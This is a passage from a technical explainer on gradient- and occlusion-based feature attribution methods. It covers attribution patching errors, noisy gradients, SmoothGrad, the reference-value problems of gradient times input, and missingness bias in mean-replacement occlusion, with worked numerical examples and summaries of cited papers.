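The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key, and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

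Kramár and colleagues also found components that attribution patching missed because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. For example, a component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1. To disrupt the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Even without these fixes, attribution patching did significantly better than the other fast methods they tried.

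*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures the errors of attribution patching in models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. It reports the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The paper's correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the slope changes. It can be applied once or in several smaller steps from one activation to the other.

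| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well on Llama's name task but did little for factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the two activations were too far apart for a second-order approximation. Integrated gradients for each attention head are another option, but Zhang and Wang estimate that computing them would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

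Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the component, rather than to the component's own activation function. The curvature of all the later layers together was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is compatible with Kramár and colleagues' findings on attention, because Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and neurons, not the queries and keys that feed directly into a softmax.

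Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in many components' estimated effects have the same sign on a given prompt. They therefore measure a small sample of effects exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computation to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation only to check large estimates.

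Because each component's error tends to recur across prompts, averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it, but the error is predictable. For factual completion, corrections learned from separate prompts cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79%.

*RelP* (2025) instead links the poor results of gradient-based methods in large networks to noisy gradients. It replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, and still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

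### Noisy gradients

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the background. One possible cause is that the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced input values for untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

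A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path whose units are all on contributes the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input turns on half of the units in each layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both of two typical inputs. Under these assumptions, half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other at each layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, which is about 1 in 17 million for 24 layers.

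The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, because their layers add to their input instead of replacing it, which gives the gradient a path that no unit can block. If the network also uses batch normalization to rescale its activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's addition is multiplied by 0.1. Most large networks, including the transformers behind language models, now have residual connections.

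The proof applies only before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that gradients fluctuated sharply in a trained image classifier. They gradually changed one image into another that looked identical to a human. The classifier gave the right label throughout, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly.

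A function can have an erratic gradient even if its output follows a simple trend. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give an example with two inputs. Let k be the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign and rounding down to a whole number. Then

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − k/2 if k is even

f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (k + 1)/2 if k is odd

| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input |
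|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 11.9) | 16 | 1, 0 | 20, 0 |
| (20, 12.1) | 16.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 12.1 |
| (20, 15.9) | 18 | 1, 0 | 20, 0 |

The output is always within 0.5 of the average of a and b, but the gradient gives one input a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0, and the slopes swap whenever a − b passes a whole number. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, someone relying on the gradient would conclude that b is irrelevant, although raising b to 15.9 increases the output by 2.

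### What SmoothGrad measures

SmoothGrad, the repair that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best maps, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. For the function above, averaging over a very wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5) at every input, which matches the overall trend. But at (20, 11.9), noise of 0.01 would be too small to change the gradient from (1, 0), because the nearest swap, at b = 12, is 0.1 away.

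SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which gives the gradient of the model's average output over those copies. It therefore measures how that average responds when all the copies shift together, whereas the plain gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the exact input. Smoothing removes the fluctuations that matter when looking for a tiny change that fools the network. It is more useful for questions about changes large enough to see.

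Even then, 50 copies may not be enough. The example network from the last section had a slope of −93.2 at x = 1, while the true slope was 2. Noise of 0.001 would average out the wiggles, but with 50 copies the result would typically still be off by about 10. Getting within 0.1 would take about 500,000 copies. Smilkov and colleagues' maps stabilized with far fewer, which suggests that real classifiers are less extreme than this example.

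SmoothGrad also doesn't fix saturation, because if the output is flat for some distance around the input, the noisy copies have near-zero gradients too. And the noise can create invalid inputs. For example, a pure white pixel becomes brighter than white in about half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such values cause up to 12.6% of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their SmoothGrad maps by eye, including a random sample of 200 images, and called their explanation for the improvement a conjecture. Yeh and colleagues tested the improvement numerically. They changed the input, used the scores to predict the change in output, and averaged the squared errors, a measure they call infidelity. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, with scores multiplied by the input, infidelity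 fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

The photograph maps did become steadier, changing about half as much when the input changed slightly. But a map that is the same for every image would be perfectly steady, so steadiness alone doesn't show that a map reflects the prediction. Yeh and colleagues also asked 16 people to work out from heatmaps whether a network relied on a picture or its caption. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, but 88% of the time with scores chosen to minimise infidelity.

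### Gradients that the data leave undetermined

A gradient can be free of noise and saturation and still have little to do with how a network classifies. The altered network with misleading logit heatmaps, described earlier, was one example. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that the same trick works with any function g(x), because e^g cancels in the softmax:

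e^(z_i + g) / Σ_k e^(z_k + g) = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged, but it changes the gradient of every logit by ∇g. Suppose a classifier's logit for "cat" is x₁ and its logit for "dog" is −x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both changes the gradient for "cat" from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The second feature now seems five times as important as the first, although it doesn't affect any probability. More generally, Sarpong and Commey note that deliberate manipulation can produce arbitrary heatmaps while barely changing the predictions.

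Logit gradients often resemble the object in the picture, which is puzzling if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that classifiers learn, as a side effect, what images of each class look like. One can treat e^(z_i) as an unnormalised probability density over images of class i. The logit's gradient then shows how to make the image more typical of that class.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulled this implied density towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while pushing the density away from the real distribution had the opposite effect. The extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit map that outlines a dog may show what the network has learned about how dogs look, rather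 than what it uses to distinguish dogs from cats.

Using probabilities instead of logits avoids this problem, but not the one that arises when features always vary together, as with the earlier networks (a + b)/2 and 10a − 9b. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers models that forecast the next value of a series from the last two, x₁ and x₂. In the data, x₂ is always an exact multiple of x₁. The table uses x₂ = 0.5x₁ and two models that agree whenever this relation holds, because the bracket in the second is then zero:

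| Model | Output at (2, 1) | Gradient | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| x₂ + 0.5 × (x₂ − 0.5x₁) | 1 | −0.25, 1.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |

The study found that the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all gave x₁ a score of zero for the first model and a nonzero score for the second. Integrated gradients fails even though every point on its path satisfies x₂ = 0.5x₁, because the partial derivative at each point measures the effect of changing x₁ alone, which never happens in the data.

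The study counts this as an error, on the principle that models agreeing on all real data should get the same scores. But an engineer might want to know what happens if a sensor fault corrupts x₁ and leaves x₂ intact. The two models would then give different forecasts, and their gradients correctly reflect that difference.

The study also requires a score of zero for any value that adds nothing once the others are known. Here x₁ and x₂ each add nothing once the other is known, so both would have to score zero, and neither would account for the forecast.

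Methods that replace a value with something realistic given the rest of the series are more promising, according to the study. All three that were tested correctly gave x₁ a score of zero for the second model. But on data where x₁ and x₂ were only partly related, two of them also gave x₁ zero for a model that used it, and the third gave it just 0.01.

Images leave far more of a network's behaviour undetermined. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) created BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class. The digit appears in the top block in some images and the bottom block in others.

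In networks trained the standard way, the gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues explain this as "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. The leaked scores may well be correct measures of sensitivity, because drawing part of a digit over the square could change the output. They mislead only when taken as evidence that the square contributed to this prediction.

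Adversarial training, which uses images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes, removed the leakage, so the gradients highlighted only the digit. Standard training includes no slightly altered squares, so it does little to determine how the network responds to them. Yeh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the adversarial training loss that includes the sizes of the gradient and second derivatives, which suggests why this training favours small, smooth gradients.

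Shah and colleagues tested gradients on ordinary image datasets by keeping only the pixels with the largest or the smallest gradients, then training new networks on each version. If gradients reflect importance, the pixels with large gradients should be more useful. They were for simple standard networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but in other cases standard networks failed the test badly. Adversarially trained networks passed consistently. However, adversarial training produces a different network, so its clearer gradients can't explain the predictions of one already in use.

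## Why multiplying by the input can mislead

Gradient times input has every problem the gradient has, and multiplying by the input adds others that would remain even if the gradient were perfectly accurate.

### The reference value is always zero

The formula contains a hidden subtraction:

x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = (x_i − 0) × ∂f/∂x_i

The product of gradient and input estimates how much the output changes because the feature has its actual value instead of zero. Sarpong and Commey describe it as integrated gradients with a zero reference and one step. The user doesn't choose this reference, and any feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it.

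In an image where 0 means black, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, but whose map can never highlight the ball. Integrated gradients with a black reference has the same problem, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) shows maps that mostly miss dark objects. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour from every pixel, so pixels of that colour score zero instead.

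With categories, the scores depend on which one happens to have the code 0. Suppose a garage adds $30,000 to a house's price. A model can use a feature that is 1 for houses with a garage, or one that is 1 for houses without. The formulas 100 + 30 × garage and 130 − 30 × no_garage give the same prices, but gradient times input gives different scores:

| Coding | House with a garage | House without a garage |
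|---|---|---|
| 1 means a garage | 30 | 0 |
| 1 means no garage | 0 | −30 |

Gradient times input can never attribute a low price to the lack of a garage under the first coding, or a high price to having one under the second. If half of all houses have a garage, mean-replacement occlusion gives 15 for a house with a garage and −15 for a house without one under either coding.

Analysts often standardize numerical features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average, so a feature at its average always scores zero. In the house-price model, standardizing the data would change the score for floor area from 240 to 40, because the same calculation would measure floor area from its average instead of from zero.

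### Two networks that differ only in how they code pixels

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the pixel coding changes but the predictions stay the same. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits, using 0 for black and 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0.

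Let m be the shift, which here is −1 for every pixel. Before its ReLU, a unit in the first layer of the original network computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b its bias. The second network has the same weights, but its first-layer biases are

b′ = b − w·m

On the shifted image, the unit therefore computes

w·(x + m) + b′ = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = w·x + b

The shift cancels, so every later layer receives the same numbers and the outputs are identical. Both networks classify 98.3% of digits correctly. In symbols, f₂(x + m) = f₁(x), and differentiating both sides with respect to x_i shows that the gradients are identical too. Call this shared gradient g_i. Gradient times input gives

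- x_i × g_i for the first network
- (x_i + m_i) × g_i = x_i × g_i − g_i for the second

A white pixel scores g_i in the first network and 0 in the second. A black pixel scores 0 in the first and −g_i in the second. So the first map shows only the strokes of the digit, and the second shows only the background and any grey edges.

The table shows this for a single unit with one white pixel, a, and one black pixel, b. Both pixels have a mean of 0.2 in the first coding and −0.8 in the second.

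| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Function | ReLU(2a − 3b + 1) | ReLU(2a − 3b) |
| Input (a, b) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2, −3 | 2, −3 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Zero replacement | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Mean replacement | 1.6, 0.6 | 1.6, 0.6 |

Mean replacement gives the same scores because the means shift with the data. Setting pixel i to μ_i + m_i in the shifted image produces the first network's mean-replaced image plus m, so the two networks' outputs match again. Zero replacement fails because zero means white in the second coding, so setting a pixel to zero paints it white. Adding 10 to every number changed the scores in the variance example for the same reason.

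Kindermans and colleagues found that the attributions from integrated gradients also changed when the reference was zero, but not when it was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad's attributions changed if those of the underlying method did, and stayed the same otherwise.

They then tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. To make gradient times input produce any chosen map s for a given image, one can set

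m_i = s_i / g_i − x_i

because g_i × (x_i + m_i) is then s_i. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as s and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The explanation of the digit then visibly contained a cat. Integrated gradients failed as well, even with the lowest pixel value as its reference, because a uniform image can't match a shift shaped like a cat. By the algebra above, mean replacement would be unaffected if each pixel has its own mean, but not if all pixels share one.

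Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must be "input invariant", meaning that its scores respond to a change in the data the same way the model does. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret reply that this requires a contribution method to behave like a sensitivity method. They prove that no map can always meet two conditions: inputs on the same linear piece of a network get the same map, and the output can be calculated from the map and the input. This is because a linear piece with n features has n weights and a constant, but the map has only n scores.

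This is a good defence of contribution scores in general, but not of gradient times input here, because mean replacement also measures contribution and passes the shift test. Each of the two maps of the digit makes a sensible comparison, one with a black image and the other with a white one. But a preprocessing step determines which comparison is made, and someone looking at the map may not know about that step. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalizing the data to cancel this particular shift would fix many of the methods, but they warn that it wouldn't work for every transformation.

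### How the image gets into the map

Multiplying by the input usually makes heatmaps of photographs look sharper, which was one of the original arguments for it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can create an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) considers the extreme case of a linear model, f(x) = w·x, with random weights. The gradient is w, which looks like white noise. Gradient times input is w_i × x_i, a noisy copy of the image that is zero where the image is black and tends to be larger in magnitude where it is bright. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same map because the gradient is constant.

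If the map shows absolute values, the expected score of each pixel is its brightness times the average size of a weight, so averaging the maps of many random models would reproduce the image. Even a single map is fairly clear. For normally distributed weights, the noise in one pixel is about three quarters of the expected score, and blurring over blocks of 3 by 3 equally bright pixels reduces it to about a quarter of that score. A viewer would see a recognisable object and might conclude that the model had detected it, although the model is untrained.

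Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients. The image dominated the result, especially when it was mostly black, as with handwritten digits. After they randomized several blocks of layers in a deep network, the network's maps still showed the outline of a bird.

The outline of an object in such a map is therefore poor evidence about the model, but the signs can be informative. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a linear digit classifier without biases and multiplied its gradients by the input. For an image of a 3, the maps for all ten classes are confined to the strokes of that 3. In the map for the class "3", nearly all the stroke pixels are positive. For an image of a 6, most pixels count against the class "1". Taking absolute values would discard the signs and leave the outline, which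 a random model can also produce.

Text is less prone to this problem. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that multiplying by the input added much of the input's structure to integrated gradients maps for images but little to those for sentences. Embeddings have no visible outline, and positive and negative products can cancel when summed over the embedding's dimensions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

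Even without the multiplication, the image can still show up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For a row of four dark pixels (0.2) followed by four bright ones (1), and an arbitrary filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts the next, the gradients of the six middle pixels are 1, 1, −1, 2, 1 and 1. The gradient is the same in the dark and bright regions because all the units there are on. One unit switches off at the edge, so the edge stands out even though nobody trained the filter to find it.

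### Biases get no credit

Gradient times input scores only the input features. In a ReLU network with biases, the heatmap leaves out the biases' contributions, and its scores generally don't add up to the full output.

Gradient times input leaves out the biases, which can help tell classes apart. The final layer's bias is the same for every input, but a hidden unit's bias counts only when the unit is on, so the biases' total contribution varies with the input. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a model that classified over 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly using only the bias term, compared with 1% for guessing.

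The pixel-coding experiment shows why it is hard to say how much of the output should be attributed to the biases. In the single-unit example, both networks output 3. The feature scores sum to 2 in the first network, where the bias adds the remaining 1, and to 3 in the second, where the bias is zero. Someone who checked whether the scores add up to the output would prefer the second map, even though the two networks do the same thing.

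In large networks the missing part can be big. Grabska-Barwińska set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. This ruined most of the classifiers that used batch normalization, whose stored averages act as additional biases. Only one of the others lost more than 1% of its performance. In ResNet-50, the class score for a photograph of a gazelle was 18.3, but at many layers the products of gradients and activations summed to a negative number.

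She then gradually removed the biases from ResNet-50 while retraining it to match its original outputs, and recovered over 99% of its performance. The totals now equalled the class score at every layer. The signed maps became more accurate, but the absolute-value maps hardly improved, so she concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) recommend building networks without biases, and report that this had a "surprisingly minor" effect on accuracy in two applications. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient stays the same as the input scales down towards zero, so gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero reference. It requires computing one gradient, whereas integrated gradients usually requires 20 to 300.

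Removing the biases also makes an all-zero input neutral, because every logit is then zero and the network favours no class. The network also has no biases to cancel a shift in the data. Even so, gradient times input still gives the black ball a score of zero.

### When zero is a meaningful reference

Ancona and colleagues argue that multiplying by the input has a better justification than producing sharper pictures, because the product measures contribution and not only sensitivity. Their argument holds in their investment example because zero dollars means no investment. Zero is also meaningful for word counts in a document and was meaningful in the addition task for LSTMs.

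Sundararajan and colleagues defend zero for images and text on similar grounds. A black image contains no objects. An embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding is a natural way to represent a word with no importance.

Even with a meaningful zero, the product is the right contribution only if the slope at the input holds all the way down to zero. *DAVE* (2026) identifies one reason why it may not in vision transformers, the image versions of the networks behind language models. These networks in effect multiply the input by factors that themselves depend on the input. With one feature, write the output as A(x) × x. The product rule gives

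gradient = A(x) + x × A′(x)

If a model's output is A(x)x, its gradient is A(x) + A′(x)x. The first term is the factor that multiplies the input, and the second arises because that factor changes with the input. For example, if A(x) = x, the output is x², but gradient times input is 2x². *DAVE* discards the second term and averages the first over altered copies of the image.

When zero isn't meaningful, one can multiply the gradient by the feature's distance from a better reference, such as its mean. Shifting the feature by a constant then leaves the scores unchanged, as with mean replacement. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that with any fixed reference, a feature whose value equals the reference is unimportant by definition. To address this, the paper proposes expected gradients, which averages the results of integrated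 gradients over many references drawn from the data.

Averaging over references helps only if the model is nonlinear. In a linear model, averaging (x_i − r_i) × g_i over references r gives (x_i − μ_i) × g_i, where μ_i is the mean of r_i, so a feature at its mean still scores zero.

### Why newer methods can give similar scores

Switching to a more sophisticated method may change little if the model is nearly linear. The theorem by Taimeskhanov and Garreau mentioned earlier covers every method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity. Its proof has three steps:

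1. Near the input x, write the model as a constant, plus a slope g_i times each feature, plus a remainder R that contains all the curvature.
2. By linearity, the method's scores for the model are the sum of its scores for these parts.
3. The constant depends on no feature, so it adds nothing to any score. Each term g_i × x_i depends on one feature, so that feature must get the whole change from the reference x′, which is g_i × (x_i − x′_i).

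The scores are therefore the gradient times the distance from the reference, plus whatever the method assigns to R. If the model is linear, R is zero and the match is exact.

The function a + b + c × a × b², evaluated at (1, 1) with a reference of zero, shows how curvature makes the methods give different results. A larger c means more curvature.

| Method | c = 0.1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.10, 1.20 | 4, 7 |
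| Integrated gradients | 1.03, 1.07 | 2, 3 |
| Shapley values | 1.05, 1.05 | 2.5, 2.5 |

To limit the size of the last part, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the method is stable. Stability means that if two models' outputs never differ by more than e, their lists of scores differ by at most L × e for some constant L. The scores for R then have a length of at most

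L × n × M / 2

where n is the number of features and M is the largest curvature.

Shapley values are stable in this sense because they depend only on outputs. Integrated gradients is not, since two models with nearly equal outputs can have very different gradients, as the sine example showed. It stays close to gradient times input when the curvature is small, because the gradients it averages are then all similar to the gradient at x.

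Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by slightly rounding off the creases. But as the rounded network gets closer to the real one, its creases get sharper and their second derivatives get larger, which weakens the limit.

They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies these axioms. For example, on a nearly linear image model with a black reference, maps from integrated gradients and Shapley values would also show the outlines in the photograph. Their agreement with gradient times input would then not be evidence that the model had recognised the object.

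## Why replacing a feature by its mean can mislead

Mean-replacement occlusion avoids several faults of the gradient methods. It gives the right contribution where the output has flattened out, and its scores don't change when someone recodes black from 0 to −1. But every score depends on the model's output for an altered input that may not resemble any real case. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of reference value to "missingness", or the absence of a feature, and points out that each choice has its own assumptions. Using the mean assumes that an average value gives the model no information and that the model responds sensibly to the altered input.

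### The mean is not a neutral value

Suppose the model that adds $30,000 for a garage is now a decision tree that splits on whether the garage feature is above 0.5. If 60% of houses have a garage, the mean is 0.6, and the tree treats the altered house as having one. If 40% do, it treats the house as having none.

| Share of houses with a garage | Score for a house with one | Score for a house without one |
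|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −30 |
| 40% | 30 | 0 |

The tree is the same in both rows, and no real house has a garage value of 0.6. In the linear model of the last section, a fractional value caused no problem because the output at 0.5 was halfway between the outputs with and without a garage.

Mean replacement can be worse for categorical features. If a dataset codes gas heating as 1, electric as 2 and oil as 3, and half the houses use gas and half use oil, the mean is 2. Replacing the feature by its mean then gives every house electric heating, which none of them has. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each fuel avoids this, but replacing those columns by their means makes every house half gas and half oil.

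Even for ordinary measurements, the average can have its own meaning. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that missingness in medical data needs a medical definition, because the standard reference values are often meaningless there. For example, the average blood pressure on a ward of sick patients may represent neither a healthy patient nor a missing measurement.

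In a photograph, a patch filled with the average colour is a visible grey square. It hides what was there, but it also adds four straight edges and a flat surface. A model that has learned to recognise tiles or boxes may respond to the edges and surface.

### The output at the mean is not the mean output

As the variance example showed, mean-replacement scores don't always explain why a prediction differs from the average one. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, calculates the size of the error for the function

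f(a, b) = (a − 1)² + b

Here a and b are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the mean input, (0, 0), the output is 1, but the average output is 2, because the variance of a adds 1 to the average of (a − 1)².

At (3, 0) the output is 4. Mean replacement gives a score of 3 for a and 0 for b, which total 3, but the prediction is only 2 above average. Averaged over all inputs, the score of a is 1. This makes it look as if a usually raises the prediction, but the average is positive only because the function's output is unusually low at the mean.

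Like Letzgus and colleagues, Hentschel argues that the reference should depend on the question being asked. If the question is why the model predicts this value instead of a neutral one, the natural neutral prediction is the average outcome for a numerical output and the overall frequency of each class for a classifier. Many inputs can produce the neutral prediction. In the example, they form the curve (a − 1)² + b = 2, which doesn't pass through the mean input.

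His method, an extension of integrated gradients, has three steps:

1. Give each input in the data a weight that is larger the closer its prediction is to the neutral one.
2. Adjust the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral.
3. Compute integrated gradients from each of these inputs and take the weighted average.

The table compares three sets of references at (3, 0). The function is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, so integrated gradients from the mean input gives the same scores as mean replacement.

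| Reference | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs in the data (expected gradients) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Inputs with a neutral prediction (Hentschel) | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

In the last row, b has a negative score even though it is at its mean, because b averages 0.44 across real inputs with a neutral prediction.

This is a good argument against using the mean input to explain a gap from the average prediction. It is a weaker reason to choose between the other two rows, because both explain the right total. Hentschel prefers his own because it uses only references that are neutral for the model. He accepts that other questions need other references. To explain why a bank rejected an application, for example, it is natural to compare it with accepted ones. His *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026) extends the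 argument to Shapley values. The choice of reference matters less for nearly linear models. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, all the reasonable references gave broadly similar results.

### Combinations that the model never saw

Now suppose that a and b have a correlation of 0.95, again with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, and that both equal 2 in the input being explained. Replacing a with its mean produces (0, 2). Neither value is unusual by itself, but among cases where b is 2, a averages 1.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so 0 is about six standard deviations below average for those cases. If the features are normally distributed, fewer than one in a billion of those cases has an a of 0 or less.

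Consider two models:

- Model 1: a + b
- Model 2: a + b + (a − b)²

The extra term averages only 0.1 over the data, while the outputs of model 1 have a standard deviation of about 2. At (2, 2) both models output 4. Replacing a with 0 lowers the output of model 1 to 2, giving a a score of 2, but raises the output of model 2 to 6, giving a a score of −2.

The −2 combines two effects. Replacing a by its mean removes a's contribution, which lowers the output by 2, and creates a mismatch between a and b, which raises it by 4. An analyst sees only the total and would probably conclude that a high value of a lowers the prediction. The training data contain almost no examples with such a mismatch, so training could do little to correct the model's response to it.

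Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of inserting false information "spoofing". Spoofing can make a model treat the input in a way it never treated any training input, as here. It can also make the model treat the input as a different but ordinary one, as when the decision tree treated a house without a garage as if it had one. So even when the altered input is realistic, the score may not measure only lost information.

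Spoofing may also explain why occlusion did so badly on the LSTMs that subtracted two numbers, although those experiments used zeros and not means.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how classifiers react to missing parts of photographs. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million, on 10,000 ImageNet images.

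A convolutional network slides filters across a complete rectangle of pixels, so any missing pixels need replacement values. Jain and colleagues used black. A vision transformer divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token that includes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens for the missing patches.

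They removed patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first, using the same saliency maps for both networks. When they blacked out half the patches at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares more than they resemble the photographs. In one example, ResNet-50 classified an image of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

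ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content is unlikely to be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The transformer's prediction stayed the same far more often. When it did change, the new prediction was usually related to the original, such as a sea slug for the flatworm.

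Jain and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the missing regions reduced the bias but left much of the content recognisable, so blurring doesn't fully remove a feature.

The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. In a further test, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too. The transformer still had much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens, so both the architecture and the method of removal reduced the bias.

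The bias affects explanations as well as predictions. LIME, an attribution method, removes many random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours filling the removed regions and compared the highest-scoring regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, maps of the same image made with different colours agreed little more than random maps would.

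Mean-replacement occlusion usually removes one patch at a time, out of perhaps 196, so its altered images are less strange than images with many patches removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the bias from removing features depends strongly on the fraction removed. But the real effect of one patch is often small too, so even a slight bias could account for much of its score.

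Sridhar and colleagues also show that transformers aren't immune when the missing patches are black. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" after they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model predicts a tumour for 50% of complete scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is

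0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

A value of zero means that the class frequencies match, but individual predictions can still be wrong because equal numbers of errors in each direction cancel.

### Backups, patch size and patch shape

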